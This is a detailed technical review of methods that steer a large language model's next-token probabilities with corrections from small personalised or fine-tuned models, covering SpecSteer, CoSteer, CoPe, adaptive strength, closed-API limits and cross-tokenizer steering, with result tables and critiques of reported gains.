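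| Exact target | | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

At the default of 0.5, every draft passes, so the result is the small personalised model's prediction and the large model has no influence. Even with the true Z, "Cheers" comes up too often, because the program can reject it and then draw it again as the replacement. Drawing the replacement from the residual would prevent this.

The output is exact when k is 1.2, the largest value of L(v) / G(v) among the three sign-offs. With k at or above that value, accepted tokens already follow the target distribution, so replacements should too. Leviathan and colleagues describe the equivalent scheme for ordinary decoding and note that it accepts fewer drafts. Over a full vocabulary the largest ratio could be in the thousands, and with k that high the large model would accept almost no drafts. In practice, k sets a compromise between the small personalised model's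 own text, which is fast to generate, and the steered text, which is slow.

Using a residual doesn't help if Z is wrong. Li and colleagues had already combined a residual with an acceptance test based on the ratio of large to small generic probabilities, but their proof that the method is exact treats Z as 1. In the sign-off example, their rule would give "Regards" 0.50, "Cheers" 0.30 and "Sincerely" 0.20, which is much further from the target than SpecSteer's result with k set to 1. SpecSteer's shortcut stays closer to the target when Z is unknown.

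*Fast Large Language Model Collaborative Decoding via Speculation* avoids the approximation by checking drafts against the combined prediction of all the models, and is still 1.11 to 2.23 times as fast as combining the predictions at every token. The checking machine then needs every model's prediction, but SpecSteer keeps the personalised model's prediction on the device.

Lv and colleagues report using greedy decoding throughout, which means always taking the most probable token, but their published algorithm accepts tokens at random. In ordinary greedy speculative decoding, a draft token passes only if it is also the large model's top token, as *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) explains. The equivalent here would be to check whether the draft token is the top token of the steered prediction, which would again require the personalised probability.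 With greedy decoding, therefore, the derivation no longer justifies the ratio test, which becomes a rule of thumb that needs experimental support. The recovery step, however, becomes correct, because the top token of N is the right replacement.

### Results for four model pairs

Lv and colleagues tested SpecSteer on LongLaMP with the 100 most active users. The small model received up to four of the user's past texts, and the large model received none. These are the ROUGE-1 scores:

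| Small and large model | Version | Abstracts | Reviews | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B and 32B | Small, context | 39.89 | 23.18 | 25.50 |
| | Large alone | 40.18 | 31.18 | 29.46 |
| | SpecSteer | 41.35 | 33.03 | 30.79 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B and 32B | Small, context | 36.81 | 26.39 | 24.53 |
| | Large alone | 38.50 | 31.73 | 29.14 |
| | SpecSteer | 39.73 | 32.70 | 30.22 |
| Qwen3 8B and 32B | Small, context | 41.38 | 32.77 | 29.02 |
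| | Large alone | 40.18 | 31.18 | 29.46 |
| | SpecSteer | 43.91 | 34.81 | 29.40 |
| Llama 1B and 8B | Small, context | 37.89 | 30.53 | 23.14 |
| | Large alone | 39.04 | 31.71 | 27.84 |
| | SpecSteer | 39.54 | 31.88 | 24.29 |

SpecSteer beat the small model in all 12 cases and the large model in 10. The 8B drafter brought the biggest gains, more than 3.5 points on abstracts and reviews, but it needs a powerful device. With the two smallest Qwen drafters, SpecSteer beat the large model by 1.0 to 1.9 points.

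The Llama pair is the clear failure. On Reddit posts, which LongLaMP calls topic writing, SpecSteer scored 24.29, while the large model alone scored 27.84. The small gains on the other two tasks don't make up for this loss. Lv and colleagues nevertheless cite this pair as evidence that the method generalises across model families.

The small Llama model seems to be the cause. Lv and colleagues also paired the same 8B Llama model with the 0.6B Qwen3 drafter, using Hayase and colleagues' byte-level technique to handle the models' different vocabularies. The score on Reddit posts rose to 29.57, 1.73 points above the large model alone. CoSteer also had its weakest result with a 1B Llama model.

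A bad drafter can do much more damage than that. In one experiment, the drafter was a 0.6B Qwen3 model fine-tuned with LoRA, instead of one with past texts in its prompt. The fine-tuning had gone badly, and the drafter alone scored only 14.20 on Reddit posts. SpecSteer scored 16.75 with this drafter, while the 32B model alone scored 29.46. The researchers present this as proof that the large model can correct a degraded drafter, but a user would have been far better off with the 32B model alone.

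Some of the smaller gains may be noise. On Reddit posts, raising the strength of the recovery step from 1.5 to 2 moved the score from 29.49 to 31.99, a bigger change than the 1.33 points SpecSteer gained over the large model in the main test. The evidence that the content of the context matters is better. When the researchers added irrelevant text to the small model's prompt, SpecSteer's score on reviews fell from 33.03 to 31.78, leaving only about a third of the gain.

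The main results don't include a baseline in which the large model has the user's texts in its prompt, so they don't show how much quality SpecSteer loses by keeping those texts on the device. The wider comparison tests SpecSteer against small models that work alone, using retrieval or fine-tuning.

### Acceptance, quality and speed

For the 0.6B and 32B pair, Lv and colleagues measured speed as well as ROUGE-1. The speeds are relative to the large model alone.

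| Method | Drafts accepted | Abstracts | Reviews | Reddit posts | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large alone | | 40.18 | 31.18 | 29.46 | 1.00 |
| Standard speculative decoding | 29–40% | 39.90 | 31.24 | 29.08 | 0.98 |
| CoSteer | | 41.98 | 32.73 | 31.26 | 0.43 |
| LightCoSteer | | 40.99 | 32.61 | 30.41 | 0.71 |
| SpecSteer, k = 1 | 37–43% | 41.85 | 33.68 | 30.45 | 1.12 |
| SpecSteer, k = 0.5 | 53–57% | 41.35 | 33.03 | 30.79 | 1.74 |
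| SpecSteer, k = 0.1 | 74–86% | 41.16 | 32.38 | 29.85 | 2.36 |
| SpecSteer, k = 0.01 | 77–87% | 40.85 | 32.00 | 29.17 | 2.43 |

At the default setting, SpecSteer was about four times as fast as CoSteer. CoSteer scored 0.63 points higher on abstracts and 0.47 points higher on Reddit posts, but slightly lower on reviews. For someone waiting for an email draft, SpecSteer's speed is worth the slightly lower scores on abstracts and posts.

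Quality mostly falls as k falls, as expected from the sign-off table. The fastest useful setting, k = 0.1, kept most of the gain over the large model on abstracts but less than a third of it on Reddit posts. At k = 0.01, the Reddit score dropped below the large model's, and generation was almost no faster. The acceptance rate had nearly stopped rising by then because the only tokens still rejected were those to which the large model gave less than a hundredth of the probability that the small generic model did.

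Correcting a small share of the tokens improved the score considerably. At 0.1, 81% of the tokens drafted for reviews passed, so the 0.6B model chose most of the words. Yet the score was 32.38, compared with 23.18 when that model wrote alone. Each replacement changes the text that the next draft continues from, so a few replacements could be enough to improve the rest of what a weak model writes.

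Lv and colleagues measure SpecSteer's 2.36-fold speedup against a large model that writes one token at a time. Their speculative baseline uses personalised drafts, which the large model often rejects. A provider could use ordinary speculative decoding with a generic drafting model and get the roughly twofold speedup that Chen and colleagues measured, but without personalisation. SpecSteer is therefore better seen as a way to personalise at about the speed of a well-run generic service than as a way to make that service faster.

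SpecSteer's claimed savings in computation are less convincing. For 100 tokens of output and a personal context of 10,000 tokens, Lv and colleagues estimate that it needs 2.5 trillion operations, compared with 6.6 trillion when the large model reads the context itself. As with CoSteer, some saving is expected with a long context. But they also estimate a large saving with only 100 tokens of context, from 4.0 trillion operations to 2.3 trillion, even though the large model then avoids little reading. The large model still has to process every drafted token, including those it rejects, and Leviathan and colleagues show that drafting saves time but requires more arithmetic. The estimate seems to count almost no computation for accepted tokens.

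## When the large model computes its own correction

If the large model can read the user's emails, or a developer can fine-tune it on them, it can predict both with and without the user's information and needs no small model. The correction is then the first prediction divided by the second. Researchers mostly use this version to strengthen an effect that a prompt or fine-tuning already has. The large model's correction is also a standard for judging a small model's correction, which is in effect an estimate of it.

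### Amplifying what the prompt does

He, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Context Steering*, run one model twice at every token, once with a sentence about the user, such as "I am a toddler", and once without it. The steered logit is

logit with context + λ × (logit with context − logit without context)

Setting λ to 0 gives the model's ordinary response to a prompt that includes the context, and setting it to −1 removes the context. The shared formula starts from the prediction without context, so its strength is 1 + λ. (The paper also prints a version for probabilities with an exponent of λ. In that version λ = 0 would remove the context, so it doesn't match the definition.)

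In-context personalisation is therefore the same as steering at strength 1 with the large model's own correction. Suppose adding the user's emails to the large model's context raises the probability of "Cheers" from 0.10 to 0.40, and lowers "Regards" from 0.60 to 0.40 and "Sincerely" from 0.30 to 0.20. Steering at strength 2 would raise the probability of "Cheers" to 0.80.

In the main experiment, Llama-2-7B-chat described films to people who liked an unrelated genre, for example *Blade Runner 2049* to a fan of comedies. Fifteen participants each rated 70 responses for personalisation from 1 to 5, without knowing the setting of λ, which ranged from −1 to 3. Ratings rose with λ (rank correlation 0.67), but participants didn't rate accuracy or whether they liked the descriptions. At λ = 3, the model described Jared Leto's performance as campy comic relief, which is a strained account of a grim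 film. On a set of science questions, accuracy fell by at most 4.6% at the same setting. The researchers warn of numerical problems from λ = 4 upwards.

A sentence such as "I am of low STEM proficiency" makes simpler explanations more likely, but it also makes all talk of science more likely. In one variation, He, Pandey and colleagues therefore estimate how strongly a text reflects a trait by subtracting the prediction under the opposite sentence instead of the prediction under no sentence. The same problem arises with a user's past writing.

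### Linear Alignment and Amulet

Gao, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Alignment*, derive almost the same rule in a different way. They take an unknown function that scores how well the model's output satisfies a preference, and approximate it as linear around the current output. They then look for the best output within a fixed distance of the current one. They find it by moving as far as the limit allows in the direction in which the score rises fastest.

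That direction is unknown too, so they estimate it by subtracting the model's output without the preference in its prompt from its output with it. The theory gives a reason to move along this difference but leaves the step size as a setting. The straight-line approximation is also reliable only for small steps, but the method is meant to go further than the prompt does.

Amulet, whose loop *CoSteer* adapted, starts from the prediction with the preference in the prompt, which is strength 1, and amplifies the preference's effect over many iterations. By the induction in the CoSteer section, the published settings give a strength of about 4.5 at 20 iterations, 5.2 at 40 and 5.9 at 80. Scores mostly peaked between 40 and 80 iterations, at five to six times the effect of the prompt. *Context Steering* warns of numerical problems at about that strength.

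Zhang and colleagues compared Amulet with Linear Alignment, the plain preference prompt and other baselines in 64 combinations of model, dataset and preference. Amulet scored highest in 75% of them and Linear Alignment in 20%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average creativity score was 0.33 with no preference, 0.34 with the preference in the prompt, 0.43 with Linear Alignment and 0.56 with Amulet. If Amulet and Linear Alignment both scale the same logit difference, which is how *CoSteer* describes Linear Alignment, their results mainly compare a higher strength with a lower one.

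Higher strength didn't always help. For Qwen2-7B, asking for verbose answers raised the score from 0.31 to 0.32, but Amulet lowered it to 0.30. The scores come from a reward model that measured only how well an answer followed the instruction, so they would not show much of the damage that heavy amplification might do elsewhere.

The gains are smaller on text by real users. In *CoSteer*, a 1.5B model that amplified its own response to the user's past texts did better than the same model with a plain prompt on all three LongLaMP tasks. ROUGE-1 rose from 39.75 to 41.49 on abstracts, from 23.08 to 26.60 on reviews and from 22.89 to 24.09 on Reddit posts. Adding a 7B model through CoSteer raised ROUGE-1 by another 6.1 points on reviews, but by less than 2 on the other two tasks. On abstracts, the amplified 1.5B model had higher ROUGE-L (25.57 against 23.61) and METEOR (29.96 against 28.20) without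 the 7B model. Someone with a phone could therefore get part of the benefit of steering without a cloud model.

### CoPe: amplifying a fine-tuned model

CoPe, the method of Bu and colleagues, applies the same idea to fine-tuning. P is now the large model fine-tuned on one user, and G is a version of the same model without that user's training. The score of a token is

log P(v) − α × log G(v)

At each step, CoPe picks the highest-scoring token among those whose probability under P is at least a tenth of the most likely token's.

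Because the program always takes the highest score, dividing every score by 1 − α changes nothing. The score then becomes

log G(v) + (log P(v) − log G(v)) / (1 − α)

This is the shared formula with a strength of 1/(1 − α). Bu and colleagues set α to 0.3 for short texts and 0.1 for long ones, which gives strengths of 1.43 and 1.11. CoPe therefore stays close to the fine-tuned model, which corresponds to a strength of 1, whereas Amulet multiplies the effect of its prompt several times. This difference makes sense because a one-line preference may barely change a model's predictions, while two rounds of training on a user's writing change them a good deal.

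The restriction to plausible tokens matters more when the strength α is high. Suppose the fine-tuned model, P, gives "Cheers" a probability of 0.60 and "Toodles" 0.01, while G, the version without the user's training, gives them 0.20 and 0.00001. With α = 1, the token with the highest ratio of P's probability to G's wins, so "Toodles" would beat "Cheers" by 1,000 to 3. The restriction removes "Toodles" because 0.01 is less than a tenth of 0.60. With α = 0.3, "Cheers" wins even without the restriction. A token below the cutoff could win only if G gave it less than 1/10^(1/α) of the probability it gives to P's top token. That is about one part in 2,000 for α = 0.3 and one in ten billion for α = 0.1, so the restriction can hardly ever have changed the outcome on long texts.

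Unlike the filter in *DExperts*, this one relies on the user's own model, so a nickname that the model has learned can pass.

### What the 10.57% measures

Bu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B in stages. They first trained it on other users' data to produce a model that knew the task but not the user. They then trained a LoRA adapter on each of the 100 users with the longest histories. Finally, they trained the adapter again with DPO, using the user's real text as the preferred response. For the rejected response, they drew three samples from the task model and took the one with the lowest implicit reward. These are the ROUGE-L scores:

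| Task | Task model | Plus user fine-tuning | CoPe | Gain over task model | Gain over user fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.204 | 0.218 | 0.239 | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Reviews | 0.122 | 0.134 | 0.146 | 19.7% | 9.0% |
| Reddit posts | 0.107 | 0.112 | 0.120 | 12.1% | 7.1% |
| Headlines | 0.179 | 0.182 | 0.184 | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Paper titles | 0.456 | 0.454 | 0.461 | 1.1% | 1.5% |

The reported average gain of 10.57% is relative to the task model, which was not trained on the user's data, so it includes the full contribution of the two rounds of user training. Relative to ordinary user fine-tuning, the average gain is 5.67%, or 0.010 in absolute ROUGE-L.

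Even that gain isn't all due to the decoding formula. On abstracts, adding the contrast to the fine-tuned model raised ROUGE-L from 0.218 to 0.232. Adding DPO instead raised it to 0.230, and using the contrast on top of DPO added another 0.009. On headlines, the contrast added only 0.002, with or without DPO.

The results on long texts are harder to interpret because Bu and colleagues applied a very severe repetition penalty of 7.0 there and none on the short texts. In the main text, they describe the penalty along with CoPe's decoding settings and don't mention whether the baselines used it too. If the baselines didn't, some of the gain could come from less repetitive writing. That would help explain the gains with other models. On abstracts, CoPe beat user fine-tuning by 29% with Llama 3.1 8B and by 43% with Qwen2.5 1.5B, which is a lot to expect from raising the strength from 1 to 1.11.

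The proxy-tuning section suggested subtracting a model trained on other people's text. Bu and colleagues tested this in CoPe on headlines, comparing such a model, which they call the task model, with the original Mistral model. Subtracting the original model gave the worst results, and subtracting the task model did better. They suggest that the task model cancels features that are not personal. Most steering methods that use a small model subtract a version that has seen no examples of the task, so they might also benefit from subtracting a task model instead.

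### When a small model's correction is an exact substitute

The first section gave the condition under which steering at strength 1 reproduces the large model's own personalised prediction, L⁺. Yuan and colleagues state a more general version. Suppose the user's information changes both models along the same likelihood ratio but to different degrees, so that for every token

L⁺(v) / L(v) is proportional to (P(v) / G(v))^κ

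Substituting this into the shared formula shows that a strength of κ recovers L⁺ exactly. If κ is 2, the information shifts the large model's log-probabilities twice as much as the small model's, so doubling the small model's correction matches the large model's.

The condition is also necessary, because the formula can only change the large model's log-probabilities by a multiple of the small model's correction, plus a constant. If the large model's own change doesn't have this form, no strength will produce it.

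The sign-off example illustrates both cases. In the first, the large model would react to the user's emails as the small one does, but twice as strongly. In the second, the email is going to the tax office. The large model would detect that this user writes "Cheers" to friends and "Sincerely" to officials, while the small model has learned only that the user likes "Cheers".

| Token | Large, no context | Small model's ratio P/G | Case 1: large, context | Case 1: strength 2 | Case 2: large, context | Case 2: strength 0.75 |
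|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regards | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Cheers | 0.10 | 3.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Sincerely | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

In the first case, a strength of 2 matches the large model's own prediction exactly, while a strength of 3 would push the probability of "Cheers" to 0.95. In the second, the closest match, measured by KL divergence, comes at a strength of 0.75, and it is still poor. No strength raises the probability of "Sincerely" above 0.31, because the small model's correction favours "Cheers" over it.

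Real models will not satisfy the condition exactly over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. In practice, it matters how closely they satisfy it and whether κ stays about the same from one token to the next. Tuning the strength can fix a correction that is only the wrong size, but fixing one that points in the wrong direction requires changing the small model.

### Do small models respond less to context?

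Yuan and colleagues write that small models "update less on in-context evidence than large ones", so the right strength is usually not 1. Their evidence comes from a privacy protocol in which a small model that can see the numbers in a maths problem steers a 7B model that can't. On a validation set, the best strength was 2 for a 0.5B model and 1 for a 1.5B model. In a closer look at the 0.5B model, accuracy was 7% at strength 0.5, 66% at 1, 75% at 2, 67% at 3 and 62% at 4.

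We would expect that pattern if κ were about 2, but it doesn't establish that κ is about 2. Yuan and colleagues measured how many answers were right, and the strength that gives the most right answers may not be the one that best matches the large model's own prediction. The steering also had to move the large model away from the placeholders that stood in for the numbers, which may take extra strength for reasons unrelated to the small model's size.

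In the same experiments, how well the correction worked depended on the task. It was a good substitute for giving the 7B model the numbers when the small model only had to copy a number into the right place. Under a lenient scoring rule, the 7B model answered 2% of the problems correctly without the numbers and 92% with them, and steering by the 0.5B model raised its score to 83%. The correction helped much less on questions that required combining facts from several private documents. On both datasets tested, steering at strength 1 closed only about 15% of the gap between a 7B model that saw just the question and one that read the documents.

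Personal writing includes both kinds of work. Copying a restaurant's name from old messages resembles the maths task. Working out from those messages how the user would turn down an invitation is more like the document task, and there a very small model may steer the large one in the wrong direction.

The results in *CoSteer* don't fit a simple rule that larger models respond more. This table shows how much METEOR rose when each model could read the user's past texts:

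| Model | Abstracts | Reviews | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.2 | 2.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.6 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 5.6 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.7 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.9 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Llama 1B | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Llama 8B | 2.6 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

On abstracts, the 7B Qwen2.5 model gained 5.6 points from context, while the 32B model gained only 3.5. The 7B model also gained more on reviews, but the 32B model gained more on Reddit posts. Averaged over the three tasks, models below 2B gained less than the larger models in their family, while going from 7B or 8B to 32B made little consistent difference. This pattern largely reconciles the two sets of results, because Yuan and colleagues' small models had 0.5B and 1.5B parameters. The averages also suggest that a 7B model may respond to personal context about as much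 as a much larger one.

However, a rise in METEOR measures κ only indirectly, because a model can change its predictions a great deal without raising the score. Amulet's tests have the same limitation and also show no clear trend. Putting a preference in the prompt raised the average score by about 0.015 for Llama 2 7B, 0.025 for the 13B model and 0.02 for the 70B model, but lowered it by 0.015 for Llama 3.2 1B.

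### When the borrowed correction does better

The 32B Qwen2.5 model did better on abstracts with the 7B model's correction than with the user's texts in its own prompt. Steering scored 33.52 on METEOR and 45.41 on ROUGE-1, compared with 30.10 and 43.33 for the prompt. If these results hold up, L⁺ is the wrong target for this pair, since matching it exactly would have made the text worse.

The 7B model may make better use of past abstracts, but the two methods also differ in strength. The prompted 32B model runs at strength 1, while CoSteer steers at about 1.78, according to the published equations. Amplification alone improved the 1.5B model's METEOR on abstracts by 2.2 points, so it might also help the 32B model. A fair test would amplify the 32B model's own correction to the same strength, but *CoSteer* applies self-amplification only to the small models.

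The more basic measurement also seems to be missing for personal data. Fei and colleagues found that small and large tuned models often favour the same tokens where instruction tuning matters, but none of these studies compares the two corrections. It would not be hard to run both models over texts that real users wrote, with and without those users' other texts in the prompt, and plot one model's log-ratio for each token against the other's. The slope would estimate κ, and the scatter around the line would show how often the directions differ.

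### Adapting the strength at each token

Even when the directions agree, one strength may not suit every token. Fan, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On Giant's Shoulders*, set it afresh at each step for models steered by fine-tuned small ones. They assume that fine-tuning would move the large model's prediction as far as it moved the small model's, in KL divergence. The program then searches for the strength, generally between 0 and 2, that makes

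(KL(N, L) − KL(P, G))² + (KL(L, N) − KL(G, P))²

as small as possible. It uses the divergence in both directions because KL divergence isn't symmetric. In the sign-off example, KL(P, G) is 0.39 and KL(G, P) is 0.36. At strength 1, the large model has moved by only 0.34 and 0.26, so the rule raises the strength to about 1.1.

This assumption conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' explanation. If a large model would respond twice as strongly as the small one, matching the small model's shift would steer it too little. The conflict may only be apparent, since Fan and colleagues steer with fine-tuned models and Yuan and colleagues with prompted ones, but neither group measured the large model's own shift. The rule also doesn't account for whether the large model has good reason to be confident. When the large model is almost certain of a fact, the rule increases the steering strength to produce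 the same shift.

In tests with Llama 2, the rule did better than a fixed strength. The scores are averages over maths, truthfulness, trivia, summarising and general knowledge:

| Small model | Small model alone | Fixed strength | Adaptive strength | 13B untuned | 13B fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | 25.33 | 31.74 | 34.86 | 29.93 | 47.79 |
| 7B | 44.13 | 44.43 | 46.09 | 29.93 | 47.79 |

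Fan and colleagues report that steering with the 7B model closes 96.4% of the gap to fine-tuning the 13B model, but that figure is the ratio of the two averages, 46.09 to 47.79. The adaptive rule closes 90% of the gap measured from the untuned 13B model, and 54% measured from the 7B model, which the user already has. A fixed strength closes only 8% of the gap from the 7B model. The adaptive rule's improvement over a fixed strength is large by this more demanding measure, even though it is less than two points.

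Steering with the 1.1B model at a fixed strength lowered the 13B model's general-knowledge score from 51.25 to 39.88, and adapting the strength brought it back only to 48.32. The rule changes only how far the large model moves in the small model's direction. It can also select poorly among several small models. When Fan and colleagues combined four 7B specialists, the trivia score fell to 22.48, compared with about 36.5 for the untuned 13B model and 52.10 for the trivia specialist alone.

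More recent work learns the amount of steering from data. *DIAL* (2026) trains an adapter of 20.6 million parameters for Gemma-2-9B that determines at each token whether to steer and how much. The adapter takes the instruction and the 16 most recent states it has edited as input, so it can steer less once a response already follows the instruction. But it changes the model's internal state instead of its logits, which requires much deeper access to the large model.

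*Context Steering* suggests a simpler way to fit a strength to a person. The researchers also run their formula backwards to find the strength λ that makes a given text most likely in a given context. They used this to rank how strongly tweets expressed a hateful idea, and the results agreed with three human raters better than a language model's direct ratings did. The same calculation on a user's past emails could give that user a strength without further training, though it would still be one number for all tokens.

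### Training the correction for the large model

Correcting a wrong direction means changing what the small model learns. Consistent proxy tuning, the method of He, Huang and colleagues from the proxy-tuning section, does this by training on the combined logits:

small model being trained + α × (large model − small untuned model)

With α = 0, this is ordinary fine-tuning. With α = 1, it is the same sum that will later write the text.

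With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for each of the small model's logits is the predicted probability of that token minus its target, which is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. In ordinary fine-tuning, the small model alone produces that probability, but here it comes from both models combined. If the large model's contribution already brings the correct token's probability to 0.95, the small model gets almost no training signal from that token. It can then use its limited capacity where the large model goes wrong.

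Consistent training improved most on ordinary proxy-tuning in the science questions, where proxy-tuning had lowered the score. The untuned 13B model scored 53.85%, proxy-tuning 50.17% and consistent training 55.85%. Directly fine-tuning the 13B model gave 66.22%, so a 7B model trained for the purpose still produced less than a fifth of the gain from direct fine-tuning. On the other five tasks, consistent training scored 0.6 to 3.1 points higher than proxy-tuning.

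This training targets the correct answer, or what the user wrote in the case of personal data, rather than L⁺. That is the better target when the large model makes poor use of the user's information. However, the small model learns to complement one particular large model, so it may need retraining whenever the provider replaces that model.

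## What the large model must expose

The program that combines the models' predictions needs the large model's next-token probabilities at every step, so the large model's provider must expose more than finished text. The large model must also continue from whichever token the program chooses, even if it gave another token a higher probability. If the large model's most likely token is "Regards" and the program picks "Cheers", the next prediction must follow "Cheers". The models also need a shared vocabulary or a way to translate between their vocabularies.

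Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, meet the first two requirements because whoever runs one can read every logit and continue from any text. Yuan and colleagues say that the usual software for serving these models offers everything their protocol needs: the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, continuation from a supplied text, and a cache so the server doesn't have to reprocess that text each time. They say hosted services offer only some of these features.

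The cloud model in CoSteer could therefore be an open-weight model that a company hosts with these features switched on. SpecSteer also requires the company to run the small generic model and the ratio test.

### Steering GPT-3.5 with five probabilities

Liu and colleagues tried proxy-tuning on a closed model, GPT-3.5. OpenAI's interface gave them log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. It also started a new reply with every request, so they could steer only one-token replies. They therefore used multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is A, B, C or D.

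Liu and colleagues aimed to update GPT-3.5's knowledge. Its training data reportedly ended in September 2021, and the 3,531 questions came from news sites between June 2022 and December 2023. They made the small tuned model by training Llama 2 7B further on ten articles retrieved for each question, and used the original Llama 2 7B as the untuned model. They adjusted only the probabilities of the four answer letters, and left out the 1.8% of questions for which none of the letters was among GPT-3.5's top five tokens.

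Steering raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%, or about 80 more correct answers. The small model had gained far more from the articles, from 28.4% to 37.2%, but it was still much weaker than GPT-3.5. So a small model can improve a stronger closed model, even through a very narrow interface. The test conditions were favorable, though, because the training articles had been chosen to match the questions.

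It also avoided two of the three requirements, because a one-token answer needs no continuation and the four letters are in both models' vocabularies. Writing an email would need both continuation and a much larger set of shared tokens. Nobody can repeat the experiment on the same version of GPT-3.5. OpenAI's API reference page, *Create chat completion*, lists that version's shutdown date as 13 September 2024.

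### What OpenAI's newer models return

That interface can now return up to 20 log-probabilities per token, but not for every model. In its guide *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from a request unless they have switched off the model's reasoning, which is the text it generates to work through a problem before it answers. Developers can't switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI describes as its most intelligent model yet, or in GPT-6.1 Sol, so neither model can supply the probabilities that steering needs.

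Users can switch reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They would have to do so to steer one of these models, so personalisation would have to be worth more to them than reasoning. Even then, the model may not return probabilities. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes getting log-probabilities from those two earlier models with reasoning off, but an empty list whenever the request also required a fixed output format.

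Continuing an unfinished reply looks like the harder problem, because OpenAI lists no setting that makes a model do this. A program could paste the unfinished email into a new request and ask for the next word, but the model would then be starting a new reply about the email. Its probabilities would reflect the chance that it repeats the last sentence or adds a comment.

The same interface does let developers add a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens, as steering does. Adding 1.1 to the logit for "Cheers" would triple its probability before renormalising, as in the sign-off example. But the adjustment stays the same for the whole reply, so it would favour "Cheers" in the opening line as well as at the end. Changing it for each token would again require continuation, and the user would have to send the provider the correction, which comes from personal data.

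Other providers set their own terms, and any of them can change what they offer. They have reason to be cautious, because anyone who selects tokens outside the provider's system can also weaken the refusals a model learned in training.

### How many probabilities are enough

Twenty probabilities cover a tiny part of a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, but a short list works well on some tasks. Yuan and colleagues varied the list's length in the maths test described earlier, where a 0.5B model that had access to the numbers steered a 7B model that didn't. Under lenient scoring, the system solved 76% of the problems with eight probabilities per token, 81% with 64 and 82% with 256.

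Short lists also save a lot of data. A list of 64 takes 516 bytes per token, while probabilities for the full vocabulary take 607 kilobytes. At 10 megabits per second, sending the full set would add about half a second to every token, so a short list might be better for a device even when the provider offers the full set.

The difficulty is handling tokens that aren't on the list. Yuan and colleagues spread the probability left over from the listed tokens evenly across the rest of the vocabulary. Every token remains possible, but an unlisted token that carries a personal detail can lose most of its probability.

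In the dinner message from the SpecSteer section, the large model gave "Gino's" a probability of 0.002, and the small model's correction multiplied it by 800. If the correction cuts every other token's probability to a fifth, "Gino's" ends up with a probability of about 89%. But if the 20 listed tokens cover 95% of the large model's probability and "Gino's" isn't among them, its share of the remaining 5% gives it a probability of about one in three million. The same correction raises that to only about 0.1%.

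A higher strength can still make "Gino's" likely despite that tiny share. At strength 2, the correction multiplies the name's probability by 640,000, bringing it to about 84%. This may be why eight probabilities were nearly enough in the maths test, which ran at strength 2. When Yuan and colleagues capped the correction's multiplier at about 22,000, accuracy fell from 81% to 67%.

The drawback is that the large model no longer helps to choose among unlisted tokens, since they all start with the same probability. If the small model scores a garbled name above the right one and both are unlisted, the large model's prediction can't correct the error.

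### When two models split words differently

Models from different developers usually divide text into different tokens. Suppose the large model has a single token for "Cheers", while the small model splits it into "Che" and "ers". The small model then has no logit for "Cheers", so the formula has nothing to add to the large model's logit for that token.

The simplest remedy, which *CoSteer* calls vocabulary mapping, is to keep only the tokens that both vocabularies contain. The program matches the two lists of tokens before writing starts, then combines logits and picks tokens only within the shared set. In the example, this excludes "Cheers". The large model might still be able to spell it with "Che" and "ers", but it would rarely do so, because its training text always had the word as one token.

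A tokenizer divides text into tokens, and a model gives low probability to splits its tokenizer never produces. Hayase and colleagues show how large this effect can be in one model, OLMo 2 1B. After "Hello", the model gives the token " world" a probability of 3%. If the text already ends in the token " wor", it gives "ld" only about 0.05%, although "world" is the obvious word, because the tokenizer never splits "world" that way.

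Their own remedy is to predict bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte, and every token is a sequence of bytes, so all models can share this tiny vocabulary. To find the probability that the next letter is C, the program adds the probabilities of all tokens that start with C.

In the sign-off example, the large model gives the letter C a probability of 0.10, through its token "Cheers". The small generic model gives C 0.20 and the small personalised model gives it 0.60, both through the token "Che". The ratio of the small models' probabilities is 3, and the steered probability of C is 0.41, the same as when all three models had a token for "Cheers". The letters after C involve no further choice. If two sign-offs began with the same letter, the program would apply the correction over several letters and renormalise after each, so the result could differ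 somewhat from token-level steering.

Predicting from the middle of a token is the complicated part. After the letters "Che", the large model may be partway through "Cheers", "Cheese" or "Chess", or it may have finished a shorter token. Hayase and colleagues' program keeps a small tree of all the splits the tokenizer could have produced and combines their probabilities. This loses very little accuracy. On English text, OLMo 2 1B scored 0.85 bits per character when predicting tokens and 0.87 when predicting characters this way (lower is better).

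The method is slower because it works one character at a time, and the average token in the English sample contained about 4.5 characters. It also suits open-weight models better than hosted ones. Adding up the probabilities of every token that starts with C requires the whole vocabulary, and a list of 20 tokens would miss most of them.

*CoSteer* uses a simpler version in which an extra symbol marks the end of a token, and both models finish their tokens at the same point. It doesn't explain what happens when only one model has a token for the letters written so far, as with "Cheers" here. If the program has to wait for a string that both vocabularies contain, this version has much the same limitation as the intersection.

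### Results across model families

Hayase and colleagues provided the best evidence for byte-level steering by combining the untuned Llama 3.1 8B with a pair of OLMo 2 1B models. Besides the maths and open-ended tests described earlier, they used MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, on which the untuned large model scored 27.8%, the small tuned model 35.2% and the combination 59.5%.

The gain is striking, but as in the Llama 2 experiments, the untuned model started low, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Steering may therefore have mainly taught it how to take the exam.

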